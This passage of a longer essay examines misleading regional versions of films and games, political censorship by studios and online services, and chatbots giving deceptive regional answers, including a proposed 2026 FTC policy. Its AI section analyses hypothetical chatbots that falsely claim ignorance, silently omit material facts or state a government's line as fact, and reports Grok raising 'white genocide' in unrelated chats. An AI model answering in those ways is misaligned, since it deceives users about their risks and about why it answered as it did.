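At the end of *Fight Club* (1999), the narrator kills his imaginary alter ego, Tyler Durden, and watches buildings explode as part of a plot to wipe out consumer debt. In January 2022, the Chinese streaming service Tencent Video released a version that replaced the explosions with a black screen and a caption. The caption stated that the police "rapidly figured out the whole plan and arrested all criminals", as translated in The Independent's *China's Tencent Video restores Fight Club's ending after facing heavy backlash*. It added that Tyler was sent to a "lunatic asylum" after his trial. RADII's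 *Cult Classic "Fight Club" Gets a Bizarre New Ending in China* points out that this is strange because Tyler doesn't exist.

Tencent had replaced the ending of *Fight Club* with a different one, described in an on-screen caption that gave no sign of the change. Films often finish with a few lines of text about what happened to the characters, so someone who had never seen the film could easily have taken the caption for the director's own.

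Reports disagreed about who was responsible. In *'Too outrageous:' Chinese censors have given 'Fight Club' a new ending*, Barrett (2022) attributed the change to China's film censors. The China Project's *Chinese censors give 'Fight Club' new ending to make police win* found no evidence that the authorities had ordered the edit, though many critics blamed China's complicated and sometimes arbitrary rules. Tencent never explained the edit. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company that can't predict what the censors will object to has good reason to cut too much in advance.

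Some Chinese viewers who knew the film were furious, while others joked. By early February Tencent had restored about 11 of the 12 missing minutes, leaving out some nudity, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent restores Fight Club ending after censorship backlash in China*. Free Malaysia Today's *Original 'Fight Club' ending restored in China after outcry* (2022) reported that Tencent didn't explain the restoration either. Someone who watched the film in January and missed the news may still think it ends with the police winning.

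The quick reversal is encouraging, but it depended on the film. *Fight Club* was more than twenty years old and had a famous ending, so many people noticed the change at once. *Notorious* reached West Germany only five years after its premiere, when most of the audience there hadn't seen it, and the reviewers didn't notice the changes. Outrage is therefore a poor safeguard for new or obscure works. The outrage over *Fight Club* was also directed at a company that could lose subscribers, and the state may never have given an order. Tencent's version at least stayed within its own service, whereas studios have changed other films for every market to satisfy one government.

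### *Wolfenstein II* and the swastika

*Wolfenstein II: The New Colossus* is a game about killing Nazis in a world where they won the war. The German version removed the Nazis and replaced the swastikas with triangular symbols. *The selective penalty for swastikas in Germany* (Bierbach and Kaminski, 2018) describes how Adolf Hitler lost his mustache and became "Herr Heiler". The makers also took his initials off his clothes, according to the technology site KitGuru. The Forward's *Hitler's Mustache Shaved In Nazi-Killing Video Game* reported that officials who had addressed him as "Mein Führer" now praised "my Chancellor". Hardly anybody was fooled. Players mocked the changes, and one suggested putting a paper bag labeled "not Hitler" over his head.

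The usual explanation was that German law required the changes. Displaying Nazi symbols is punishable by up to three years in prison, but the law has an exception, the "social adequacy clause", for uses such as art, science and teaching. Filmmakers relied on it to show swastikas in German cinemas. The Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body (USK), which rates games in Germany, didn't apply the exception to games and allowed no Nazi symbols in them, including Hitler's face.

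This became embarrassing when *Attentat 1942*, a game about the Nazi occupation based on Czech survivors' experiences, won a prize at a German festival but was unavailable in Germany. The USK changed its practice less than four months later, in August 2018, according to Gamepressure's *Swastikas and other Nazi symbols are no longer censored in German games*. It now decides game by game whether the clause applies. The German games association argued that games can prompt people to think about the Nazi era and reach young people better than other media, according to PC Gamer's *Germany lifts ban on swastikas in videogames*.

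Under the new rule, the USK still has to approve any use of the symbols. Publishers can resubmit older games in their original form, and the next *Wolfenstein* game came out uncensored in Germany in July 2019, according to Thumbsticks (2019).

The prohibition hadn't changed, but officials and the ratings board had changed how they interpreted an existing exception. This makes the case awkward for anyone who wants to obey local law narrowly. The publisher could honestly have told players that it had removed the symbols to comply with German rules. That notice would have been accurate about the practice of the time but misleading about the law, which may never have required the changes. A notice that named the clause and the ratings board would have shown critics where to direct their complaints.

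*Wolfenstein II* also concealed less than *Casablanca*. Players could tell what had been replaced, because the dictator is called Heiler and commands an army of obvious Nazis with the wrong badge. Larsen, the Norwegian physicist, gave *Casablanca*'s viewers no such clue.

### Monty Python on American television

In 1975 the American network ABC bought two 90-minute specials, each made from three episodes of the British comedy series *Monty Python's Flying Circus*. The group's contract let the BBC license the recordings abroad, but gave it no right to change a program after recording it. The BBC therefore had no authority to permit edits, but it allowed its American distributor, Time-Life, to edit for commercials and censorship.

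ABC broadcast the first special on October 3 with 24 of its 90 minutes missing. It cut some material to make room for commercials and said it cut other material for being offensive, including the words "hell" and "damn" in a program that aired at 11:30 p.m. The writers first saw a tape in late November, then sued to stop the second special, planned for December 26.

The trial judge, Morris Lasker, agreed that the editing had damaged the work. He refused to stop a broadcast so close to its date, but ordered ABC to announce that Monty Python dissociated itself from the program. An appeals panel suspended that order and let ABC show only a brief statement at the start that it had edited the program. The appeals court later sided with the writers in *Terry Gilliam et al. v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc* (Lumbard, 1976) and ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts.

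Lumbard's first reason was that the unauthorized editing probably infringed Monty Python's copyright in its scripts. His second, which matters more here, rested on the Lanham Act, a trademark statute that bans false descriptions of goods. He used it because American law did not give authors the "moral right", recognized in many European countries, to have the public see their work as they made it. ABC's natural defense was that Monty Python really had written and performed everything in the program. Lumbard replied that a description can be technically true and still create a false impression.

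He argues, roughly, that the credit leads viewers to believe they are watching Monty Python's work. If somebody else has changed it substantially, they are seeing something the group didn't make, and they can't know this because they have only the broadcast to go on. So they judge the writers by another person's work, and if they find it bad, they won't watch the group again. The risk was serious in 1975 because the broadcast was the group's first chance at a national network audience in the United States, and many viewers had never heard of them.

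ABC's cuts made one sketch hard to follow. An upper-class family is discussing whether words sound "woody" or "tinny". When the father moves on to words with sexual overtones, the mother pours a bucket of water over him. ABC removed that part, so its viewers saw him dry and then, without explanation, soaked. Viewers new to Monty Python could have concluded that the writers couldn't construct a joke, and Lumbard called the result "a mere caricature of their talents".

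The judges disagreed about whether a label would have solved the problem. Murray Gurfein agreed that the editing broke the contract and infringed the copyright, but he thought a label would have been enough under the Lanham Act, which deals with wrong information about where a product comes from and doesn't protect artistic integrity. If ABC made it clear that the group had not approved the editing, viewers would no longer be misinformed. The writers would have to use some other law to complain about the quality of the edited sketches.

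The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression left by a broadcast. A viewer who knows that ABC cut something still can't see what it was, so she can't tell how good the original was. People who tuned in a few minutes late would also miss an announcement at the beginning. Gurfein suggested that ABC could repeat the label during the program for late viewers, but he didn't really have an answer to the first problem.

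I think both sides were right about different things, or at least their disagreement comes from two different questions.

A label such as "Edited by ABC" can tell a viewer who is responsible for what she saw, but not what was in the missing 24 minutes. A label reading "ABC has removed 24 minutes, including the middle of several sketches" would have met more of the majority's objection, because a viewer puzzled by the wet man would at least have known that ABC was responsible.

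The ruling is a limited precedent. It was preliminary, so the court decided only that the writers would probably win, and it relied heavily on the size of the cuts and the terms of the contract. The law firm Finnegan reads it together with the Supreme Court's later *Dastar* decision, which interpreted the "origin" of goods narrowly, so an American court today might be closer to Gurfein's view. The decision also protected the writers and gave viewers no claim of their own. Viewers' mistaken impressions mattered only because they harmed the writers. Labels on modified films came later, from other disputes.

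### When a version misleads

Every translation changes the words, but people who watch Bogart dubbed into German know he performed in English. A misleading version has three features that ordinary translation lacks. The audience believes the altered part matches the original. The change is material, meaning that it would alter how a reasonable viewer understands or judges the work. And nothing in the version discloses the change.

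People who go to a dubbed film accept new voices, approximate jokes and some lines rewritten to fit the actors' lips, but not a new plot. The West German audience of *Weißes Gift* knew it was hearing a translation but was still wrong about the subject of Hitchcock's film.

The game translators who named a sword "Painkiller" deceived nobody because the change wasn't material, even though players weren't told that the original name was different. The third feature explains why *Fallout 3* differs from *Casablanca*. Removing the nuclear explosion was a material change, but Bethesda had announced it in advance, so Japanese players were disappointed but not misled.

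*Wolfenstein II* mostly lacks the first feature, since its players knew what they were missing. The second Monty Python special is harder to classify. It carried a label, so viewers knew that ABC had edited the program, but they probably didn't know that the editing had ruined the jokes. A label therefore has to be informative enough to correct the particular mistake that the change causes. The 1969 *Notorious* had a label that reinforced the mistake by assuring viewers that the dub was faithful.

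*The Big Lift* (1950) fits the account badly. In Twentieth Century Fox's film about the Berlin airlift, an American airman falls in love with a German woman, Frederica. She wants to marry him only to get to the United States and rejoin her husband, a former SS man, and the airman leaves her when he finds out. West German cinemas showed this version in English in 1950. Three years later Fox released a German dub, about half an hour shorter, called *Es begann mit einem Kuß* ("It Started with a Kiss"). *Censorship, Scripts, Suppression, and Selection* describes how Fox created a happy ending by reusing an earlier shot and adding a line, so that the airman takes Frederica home as his wife. Fox also cut a scene in which another American beats up a man he takes for a guard from his old prison camp.

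These changes were as material as those to *Casablanca*. But the original had already played in West Germany, and *Der Spiegel* told its readers that Fox had defused the film for German consumption, so some people in the audience knew. Others may have had no belief about an original, because they had bought tickets to a romance with a German actress, under a title that didn't suggest the airlift film of 1950. Fox was also altering its own production, so it doesn't seem to have wronged an author the way ABC did.

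Fox seems to have deceived even moviegoers who had never heard of *The Big Lift*. They would have come away believing that Hollywood had made a film in which a German woman's love for an American is sincere, when the original was much more suspicious of her. They would therefore have been mistaken about what the Americans had to say about Germans.

The account can cover this if the first feature includes beliefs about whose story it is, as well as beliefs about a particular earlier work. It also has to be applied to each viewer separately, because the same screening could mislead one person but not the *Spiegel* reader in the next seat. A distributor can't know which viewers are already informed, and it can't count on a magazine to inform the rest. A line in the opening titles saying that Fox had shortened the film and changed its ending would have reached both viewers.

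## When a regional model deceives its user

A recut film can mislead a moviegoer about what the studio made. A chatbot's answer has no original version, but it can still give the user a false belief about the world or about why the chatbot answered as it did.

In this section, a regional model deceives its user when a developer or its government customer has arranged for an answer that they could expect to cause or sustain a false belief. The definition includes sustaining a false belief because an answer can leave a user's existing mistake in place without adding to it. It excludes hallucinations, which a model makes up because of its technical limits, because nobody planned the false beliefs they cause. Whether the model can intend anything doesn't matter, because people chose the behavior.

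Users can reasonably expect a chatbot to try to answer the question they asked, even if few think it is always right or complete. They can also expect that nobody has told it to hide the important part of the answer, and that any reason it gives for refusing is the real one.

People rely on the answers. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, cites Pew Research Center surveys which found that about half of American adults use chatbots and that people click on the sources in an AI search summary only 1 percent of the time. This is evidence about habits more than beliefs, since someone may skip the sources because the question was trivial.

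What a user can reasonably believe also depends on where she is and what she knows. Someone who asks a Chinese chatbot about the Communist Party may well expect censorship. That expectation only partly protects her, because she can't tell from it whether the chatbot censored a particular answer.

### One question, five answers

Suppose Thailand banned publishing figures on prosecutions for insulting the king, which it hasn't done. A user in Bangkok tells a chatbot she is thinking of sharing a joke about the king, and asks how often people get prosecuted for that sort of thing. The model has FIDH's figures, which show hundreds of prosecutions, many over online expression. It could answer in five ways.

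| Type of answer | What the chatbot writes | False belief it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with notice | "Thai law bars me from giving prosecution figures here. I can explain the law itself." | None |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | A wrong guess about the reason |
| Claimed ignorance | "I have no information about prosecutions." | There is nothing to find |
| Smooth omission | "The penalty is three to 15 years in prison. Courts decide each case on its facts." | Sharing a joke carries little real risk |
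| Government's version | "The courts punish only people who threaten violence." | Jokes are legal |

When a model refuses a request and discloses the refusal, the user lacks the information but isn't misled. She knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. But the notice has to be true. A developer that blames its own safety policy when the real reason is a ministry's order deceives her about the reason, and so does a model that cites a rule it doesn't apply evenly.

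The bare refusal is harder to judge. Chatbots refuse many kinds of requests, so she might wrongly conclude that her wording was the problem, or that the model refuses this question everywhere. But the refusal doesn't push her toward either conclusion, and she knows she hasn't got an answer. It is evasive and unhelpful rather than deceptive, unless the developer has told users that the model refuses only dangerous requests.

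When a model claims to have no information that it does have, it makes a false statement about itself. This hides the subject better than a refusal because it gives the user no reason to keep looking. If the developer removed everything about the prosecutions from the training data, the claim would be true, but she would still take the gap for an accident. The court in the Monty Python case said that a technically true description can create a false impression. An honest answer would tell her that the developer had left the subject out. Models also claim ignorance by mistake, so one such answer proves little, and a critic would need to find the pattern over many attempts.

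The smooth omission is the hardest case for any definition, because every answer leaves something out. The same two sentences would have misled nobody if she had asked only for the penalty, but she asked about prosecutions and mentioned what she was planning to do. The missing figures could change her decision, and she has no reason to suspect that a government wanted them left out. The developer can truthfully say that every sentence is accurate, but that is a poor defense, because the answer works only if she mistakes it for a reply to her question. In practice this may be the most effective of the five, because a fact-checker could catch the false sentence in the government's version but would find nothing to correct here.

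A chatbot clearly deceives its user when it states the Thai government's version as fact. Adding "according to the Thai government" removes the false assertion, but if the chatbot gives no other account, it still leaves out the alternatives without telling the user. Some official versions are one side of an honest dispute, such as a claim to a border region. Presenting that side as settled misleads the user about whether a dispute exists, even if the government turns out to be right.

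### When the notice itself is illegal

A government that censors a fact may also ban any mention of the censorship, because a notice would itself reveal information. A user who is told that the model can't provide prosecution figures learns that the figures exist.

If a government bans notices that explain refusals, the developer can still have the model refuse without explanation. It could also tell users in every country, on a public page, that some governments forbid it to explain its refusals. The user in Bangkok would then have some idea of what an unexplained refusal might mean, although she might never see the page, and the government might punish the company's local staff for publishing it. The developer doesn't need to have the model claim ignorance or leave things out without saying so, because a law against explaining a refusal doesn't require a false explanation.

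Some laws could go further and require a censored answer to look complete. A developer that gave such an answer would be deceiving its users, so it would have to disobey, stop answering on the subject or withdraw the service. Someone could reply, as Google did about its filtered search engine in China, that users are better off with one misleading answer and a working service than with no service. That may be true, but the answer would still be deceptive, and the harm isn't limited to that answer. Once users learn that the chatbot silently cut an answer about the king, they have reason to doubt what it tells them about medicine.

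### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

American consumer law already has a test for deception, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, proposed applying the test to hidden changes in AI answers. The test comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act and has three elements:

- A company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice.
- This is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
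- The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company actually fooled anyone in particular, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) builds a theory on these elements, starting from the claim that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for the best output they can produce. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The statement also says that over 90 percent of users don't check AI answers further. The Commission took that figure from a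 *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research.

If a company then secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal, the Commission thinks it is likely to deceive its customers. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the main example, in which a company trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary hallucinations don't count as this kind of deception, although a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. Measures for cybersecurity or against speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect are also excluded, according to *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen.

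The motive doesn't matter either. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists political pressure, public pressure and the wish to avoid liability under a state law among the motives the statement covers. This point bears most directly on regional models. A developer that secretly changes an answer is still hiding the change from users, even if a local law requires the change.

The Commission's own example of such a law is weak. Colorado's original AI act required companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage protected groups, but in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Commission argues that the new law raises many of the same concerns, because a developer could be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate, and might quietly distort the product's outputs to reduce that risk.

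The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe the law quite differently in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). The law covers systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It requires documentation and notices to the people affected, and it divides the blame for discrimination that state law already prohibited. None of these provisions requires a company to give a false answer. ZwillGen adds that reducing bias often improves accuracy. Early facial recognition systems worked well on white men and poorly on other people, and fixing this made them more accurate overall. A law ordering a chatbot to hide prosecution figures would have illustrated the Commission's principle much better.

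A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing, but the Commission says a line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single announcement that later marketing obscures. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. Arnold & Porter points out that nobody knows whether a general statement that outputs comply with applicable law would be enough. It probably shouldn't be, because the user in Bangkok could read that statement every day and still not notice when an answer leaves something out. The notice that OpenAI promises in each affected response would tell her that it had.

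The proposal isn't in force. The FTC (2026) announced it on July 1 after a 2–0 vote and took comments until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as proposed, with no effective date, and the FTC doesn't seem to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would only explain how the Commission interprets Section 5, and courts could disagree.

### Is there a neutral answer to depart from?

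The most basic objection, made by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is that a model has no accurate state to begin with, so nobody can suppress its accuracy. A newly trained model imitates patterns in text, and developers make it useful through further training that depends on their judgment at every step. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, and no regulator could say which of their lists was accurate. All of them chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

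This is a strong objection to policing a model's general slant, but a weaker one to policing regional changes, because the same developer's model in another country provides a comparison. If users in Boston regularly get the prosecution figures and users in Bangkok regularly get a smooth paragraph without them, an investigator can see the difference without a theory of neutrality. But the comparison doesn't show which version is right, and it misses any slant that the developer applies everywhere.

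The digital-rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may cover a company that advertises one behavior and secretly builds in a different one. ZwillGen proposes that the Commission ask what a company claims about its system and whether it can support those claims. OpenAI's promise about notices in ChatGPT is one such claim. If ChatGPT were designed to leave out figures silently because of a local law, the Commission could compare the promise with the product without deciding what the best possible answer was.

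### What a reasonable user expects

Other critics dispute the Commission's account of what consumers expect. The digital-rights groups point out that the Commission cites no survey of what people expect from AI, and that the advertisements it quotes make different promises. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a research group in Washington, argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, so a company can't deceive anyone by obeying it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds that discrimination in hiring or lending is illegal conduct rather than truthful speech that a state is suppressing.

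This seems right for Colorado. A job applicant expects the software that screens her not to discriminate, and a law that requires this confirms her belief.

EPIC's argument is too broad to serve as a general principle. The user in Bangkok may well expect a chatbot to obey Thai law and still not know that figures were left out of her answer to comply with it, which leaves her with a false belief about her risk of going to prison. If EPIC's argument covered her case, any government could make silent censorship honest by passing a law. Her case differs from the Colorado applicant's because the applicant gets the treatment she expects, while the user in Bangkok gets an answer that looks complete but isn't.

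### Compelled speech and political use

The critics also object to the Commission's remedy. Under American law, the government can often require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. The digital-rights groups argue that the Commission instead wants companies to confess that they have put ideology ahead of accuracy. They compare this to an agency ordering newspapers to carry a disclaimer whenever the agency thinks their politics have affected their reporting. The ACLU considers a developer's rules about what its model should say a form of editorial judgment, like a social network's rules on what to remove.

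Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply is more convincing when the disclosure is a fact about the answer. A company can say "We removed prosecution figures because of a Thai order" without taking a view on the monarchy, but few companies would accept a contested description such as "We subordinate accuracy to equity." A notice rule for regional changes could therefore avoid much of the constitutional problem.

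The digital-rights groups suggest their own factual disclosures, including publishing a model's system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Publishing the prompt would expose a regional instruction written into it, but not a change made in post-training, the method OpenAI uses.

The fear that the statement will be used politically is harder to answer. The statement grew out of an executive order by President Trump, and its examples of distortion, "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", come from one side of American politics. The digital-rights groups report that the Commission took no action when Grok, after various updates, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and praised Elon Musk extravagantly. They contrast this with the treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called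 a "radical left, woke company" and whose products he ordered federal agencies to stop using. The groups expect the Commission to use the statement against Anthropic, and warn that a later Commission with other politics could use the same power over answers about vaccines or the climate.

Opposition extends beyond the left. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group, warns against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech but urges it to show restraint.

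A vague standard makes selective enforcement easier, and the Commission concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Supporters can answer that selective enforcement is a danger with any law and that Section 5 already applies to AI companies, but this only partly answers the concern. A company that fears an investigation may change its model to please the government of the day, and the regulator would then be steering the model without disclosing it. Officials would have less room to do this if enforcement were limited to false statements about a product and omissions that an outsider can check.

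FDD, by contrast, wants the Commission to cover more. It argues that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media shape American models' answers because their material is free and plentiful, and that a chatbot should say when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by an adversary. No developer arranged this influence, so at first it is closer to a defect than to deception. A developer who knows about it and keeps advertising objective answers is harder to excuse. But users have the same interest in knowing about a government's influence whichever government it is, and a label reserved for America's adversaries would presumably miss a chatbot that follows the official line of a monarchy friendly to the United States.

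### Foreign law and American users

The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies in August 2025, warning that they might violate Section 5 if they censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government. The main foreign laws he cited were the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. He was concerned that companies would apply one set of rules everywhere because it was simpler than confining each rule to its own territory.

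A chatbot that infers location from language could deceive a user by accident, by giving a Thai speaker in Boston the answer meant for users in Thailand. She has even less reason than they do to suspect an omission, since no Thai order applies to her. A notice would correct her false belief, but she would still be missing the figures for no good reason, so the developer also needs a better signal of where users are.

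The letters and the 2026 statement also differ in what the Commission can do about the conflicting law. The Commission argues that federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict, but it can't make that argument against Thailand. If Thai law forbids a developer to explain an omission and American law forbids the developer to hide one, the developer would have to keep the restriction inside Thailand and refuse openly there.

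## When adaptation became political censorship in film, search and online services

A restriction can be political censorship even when the developer is open about it. If a model refuses to discuss criticism of the monarchy inside Thailand, says so, and answers normally everywhere else, its developer deceives nobody but may still be helping the Thai government keep that criticism from Thais. Whether such a restriction is censorship depends largely on whom it protects.

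Two cuts that Chinese censors wanted in Hollywood films show the difference between adaptation and political censorship. *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020), a study by the writers' free-expression group PEN America, reports that the Chinese version of *Mission: Impossible III* (2006) lost a shot of tattered underwear on a Shanghai clothesline, and the Chinese version of *Skyfall* (2012) lost a reference to police torture. The first cut spared the city minor embarrassment, while the second concerned abuse by officials, which the public has reason to hear about.

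In this section, political censorship means removing or changing material because it would embarrass people in power or help their critics, whether a government demands the change or a company makes it to please one. Censorship is worse when officials request it informally, such as by phone, because people have no written law to challenge. It also does more harm when people outside the country lose access to the material.

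### *Red Dawn* and *Pixels*

The 2012 remake of *Red Dawn* began as a film about a Chinese invasion of the United States. After filming, its makers turned the invaders into North Koreans, partly by digitally replacing Chinese flags and insignia. They also dropped a backstory in which China was in effect repossessing the United States over its unpaid debts.

MGM produced the film but went bankrupt in 2010, and according to PEN America, Sony took over distribution. MGM insiders told the magazine *Vulture* that their studio could have done as it liked, while Sony had too much other business to risk offending China. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that Chinese diplomats had used a production company with offices in both countries to raise the matter with the filmmakers.

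*Red Dawn* was unlikely to reach Chinese cinemas with either villain, so this wasn't localization in the usual sense. The filmmakers changed what audiences outside China would see, apparently to keep the Chinese government happy. One Hollywood producer argued that it hardly matters who the villain is in a film like this. That may be true of *Red Dawn* as art, but the change removed the unpaid debt, which was the closest the film came to a political idea.

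Sony executives were franker about their reasons in emails that hackers stole in 2014. They removed a shot of aliens bringing down the Great Wall from every country's version of the comedy *Pixels* (2015). One executive warned against changing only the Chinese version, because bloggers would compare the versions and "we set ourselves up for the press to call us out".

Comparing regional versions of a film or chatbot may not reveal censorship, because a company that fears the comparison can give everyone the censored version.

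A small change can also remove the point of a story. In Max Brooks's novel *World War Z*, a zombie plague starts in China because Brooks needed a government that controlled the press and would hide the outbreak long enough for it to spread. Paramount had the film's dialogue changed so that the virus no longer came from China, and an executive said it was "not a huge plot point". The film was still never released in China.

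### How studios learned to censor in advance

No Chinese official seems to have asked Sony for the cut in *Pixels*. Sony's executives guessed what might cause trouble and removed it themselves. Tencent may have done the same when it rewrote the ending of *Fight Club*. PEN America describes the conditions that give companies reason to make such guesses.

China normally admits only 34 foreign films a year on terms that give the studio a share of ticket sales, about 25 percent. Officials also decide when a film opens, how many screens it gets and how much advertising distributors may buy, so they can reward cooperative studios and punish difficult ones.

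The rules are also vague. Among many other things, a 2016 law bans films that harm "national dignity, honor or interests". Censors usually deliver their objections by phone or in person, so filmmakers have no written record to learn from. Officials can also change their minds, as they did when they pulled *Django Unchained* after Chinese cinemas had begun showing it.

A studio that offends the Chinese government can hurt its parent company. In 1997 Hollywood released three films critical of China. *Kundun* and *Seven Years in Tibet* were about the Chinese takeover of Tibet, and *Red Corner* was about the Chinese police and courts. None of them opened in China, which barred the companies behind them from doing business there for five years. According to the political scientist Stanley Rosen, China was then about as big a film market as Peru. But Disney, which had backed *Kundun*, wanted to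 expand there. In October 1998 its chief executive, Michael Eisner, apologized for the film to Premier Zhu Rongji and added that "the good news is that nobody watched it". Disney had much more to lose after it later took a large stake in a Shanghai theme park that cost more than $5.5 billion.

Under these conditions, studios benefit from cutting material early. Reshooting a scene is expensive, and a late Chinese opening gives pirates time to take some of the audience. Studios therefore have consultants look for potential problems in story pitches and early screenings. Dropping an idea at the pitch costs almost nothing, and the public never hears about it. Michael Berry, director of the Center for Chinese Studies at UCLA, thinks the bigger story is "what is not ever even getting greenlit".

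Films that were never made are nearly impossible to count. PEN America relied on press reports and interviews with people, most of whom would not give their names, and the five largest studios declined to comment or didn't reply. A studio might turn down a film about Tibet only because it expects to lose money. The Sony emails are the best evidence because the executives didn't expect the public to read them.

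### The studios' defense

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, said in 2013 that adjusting films for different markets was "a commercial reality" and that China had a right to decide what enters the country. Mike Medavoy, a former chairman of TriStar Pictures, asked, "Who are we to tell other people what they should and should not censor?"

These are decent arguments for making a separate Chinese version. PEN America itself opposes leaving the market, because Chinese audiences would lose American films altogether. But China's right to decide what enters China doesn't extend to what plays in the United States. PEN America asks studios to confine any cuts made for Beijing to the version shown in mainland China, even though this would make the cuts easier to spot.

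In Chinese state media, Zhang (2020) accused PEN America of hypocrisy in *PEN America imposes double standards of free expression in Hollywood*, calling its study "US-style censorship" that tells Hollywood what to do. The charge has some merit because, as PEN America acknowledges, the Pentagon lends bases and experts to films it thinks will reflect well on the armed forces. But a producer who rejects the Pentagon's terms can find equipment elsewhere and still show the film to Americans, while one who rejects the Chinese censors' terms can't show it in China.

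### *Patriot Act* in Saudi Arabia

In an episode of his Netflix comedy show *Patriot Act* released on October 28, 2018, Hasan Minhaj criticized Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen. In December, the Saudi communications regulator notified Netflix that the episode broke the country's cybercrime law, according to PEN America. Netflix withdrew the episode only in Saudi Arabia, but the free-expression group still objected.

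Netflix said it had pulled an episode of *Patriot Act with Hasan Minhaj* "only in Saudi Arabia" and after "a valid legal request", Firstpost (2019) reported. The episode remained available in other countries and on YouTube, according to Fox News' *Netflix pulls 'Patriot Act with Hasan Minhaj' episode*.

Netflix's removal of the episode in Saudi Arabia was close to what supporters of narrow compliance ask for. A regulator cited a law, Netflix limited the removal to the regulator's territory, and it later published a list of such removals. It was also a clear case of political censorship, because a government used the law to stop its own people from watching a comedian criticize their ruler. PEN America said the removal "legitimizes repression", as quoted in Associated Press' *Netflix criticized for yanking comedian’s episode in Saudi Arabia*.

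Article 6 of the Saudi law covers material "impinging on public order, religious values, public morals and privacy", according to Silicon Republic's *Netflix pulls Hasan Minhaj comedy episode after Saudi legal threat* (2019). A regulator could fit almost any criticism of a prince under "public order", so we learn little from Netflix's assurance that the request was valid.

Netflix's best defense is that Saudi subscribers lost only one episode. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, such as Grok in Turkey, because a developer can't remove a criticism from a chatbot's answers as cleanly as Netflix can remove an episode.

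### Profiles on LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network Microsoft owns, launched a Chinese version in 2014 that was based from the start on the government's requirements for social media, according to Global Voices' *Is the shutting down of Chinese LinkedIn the end of foreign big* (2021). By 2021 it had 54 million users in China, McGregor (2021) reported.

From March 2021, Chinese officials pressed LinkedIn to moderate its content better, according to Fortune (2021). LinkedIn blocked several American journalists' profiles in China because of "prohibited content". It also blocked the profiles of academics and government employees, according to DW's *Microsoft shuts down LinkedIn in China* (2021).

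Because LinkedIn blocked the journalists' whole profiles, a recruiter in Shanghai would have been unable to see even the jobs and degrees that censors hadn't objected to. The phrase "prohibited content" also doesn't identify the offending line, so a journalist would have to guess what to delete. LinkedIn's users, like Hollywood's writers, could therefore end up censoring themselves.

In October 2021 LinkedIn announced that it would close its Chinese version. According to Search Engine Land, it blamed "greater compliance requirements" but also said that it had done better at helping people find jobs than at helping them share and stay informed. Helping people find jobs is a real defense of the years it spent in China, since most people there presumably cared more about getting a job than about seeing an American reporter's profile.

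LinkedIn planned to stay in China with a replacement called InJobs, which would have job listings but no social feed and no way to share articles. Its Chinese staff called reports of a shutdown inaccurate, according to Forrester's *LinkedIn Has Not Given Up On The China Market*.

A company can drop its feed instead of censoring it. Everyone loses the chance to discuss the news there, but nobody reads a feed from which the company has removed only the government's critics. Similarly, an AI developer unwilling to enforce a country's political rules could offer only a translation or coding tool there. Users would get much less than a full chatbot, but the developer wouldn't have to give them a censored account of politics.

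### Zoom's closed accounts

LinkedIn blocked the profiles only in China. Zoom, an American video-meeting company, enforced Chinese rules on people in the United States.

In September 2019 China switched off Zoom's service without warning, and multinational companies that depended on it urged Zoom to get it restored. According to Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020), the company's offer to China included moving Chinese users' data there and appointing a contact for law enforcement. The plan also mentioned software to detect illegal activity in meetings hosted in China, but Zoom says it never built the software. China restored the service in November.

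The contact was Xinjiang Jin, an employee in China. That October, he told colleagues that the police wanted details of Zoom's "routine monitoring" of subjects such as the Hong Kong protests and illegal religions, according to a federal complaint quoted by CyberScoop.

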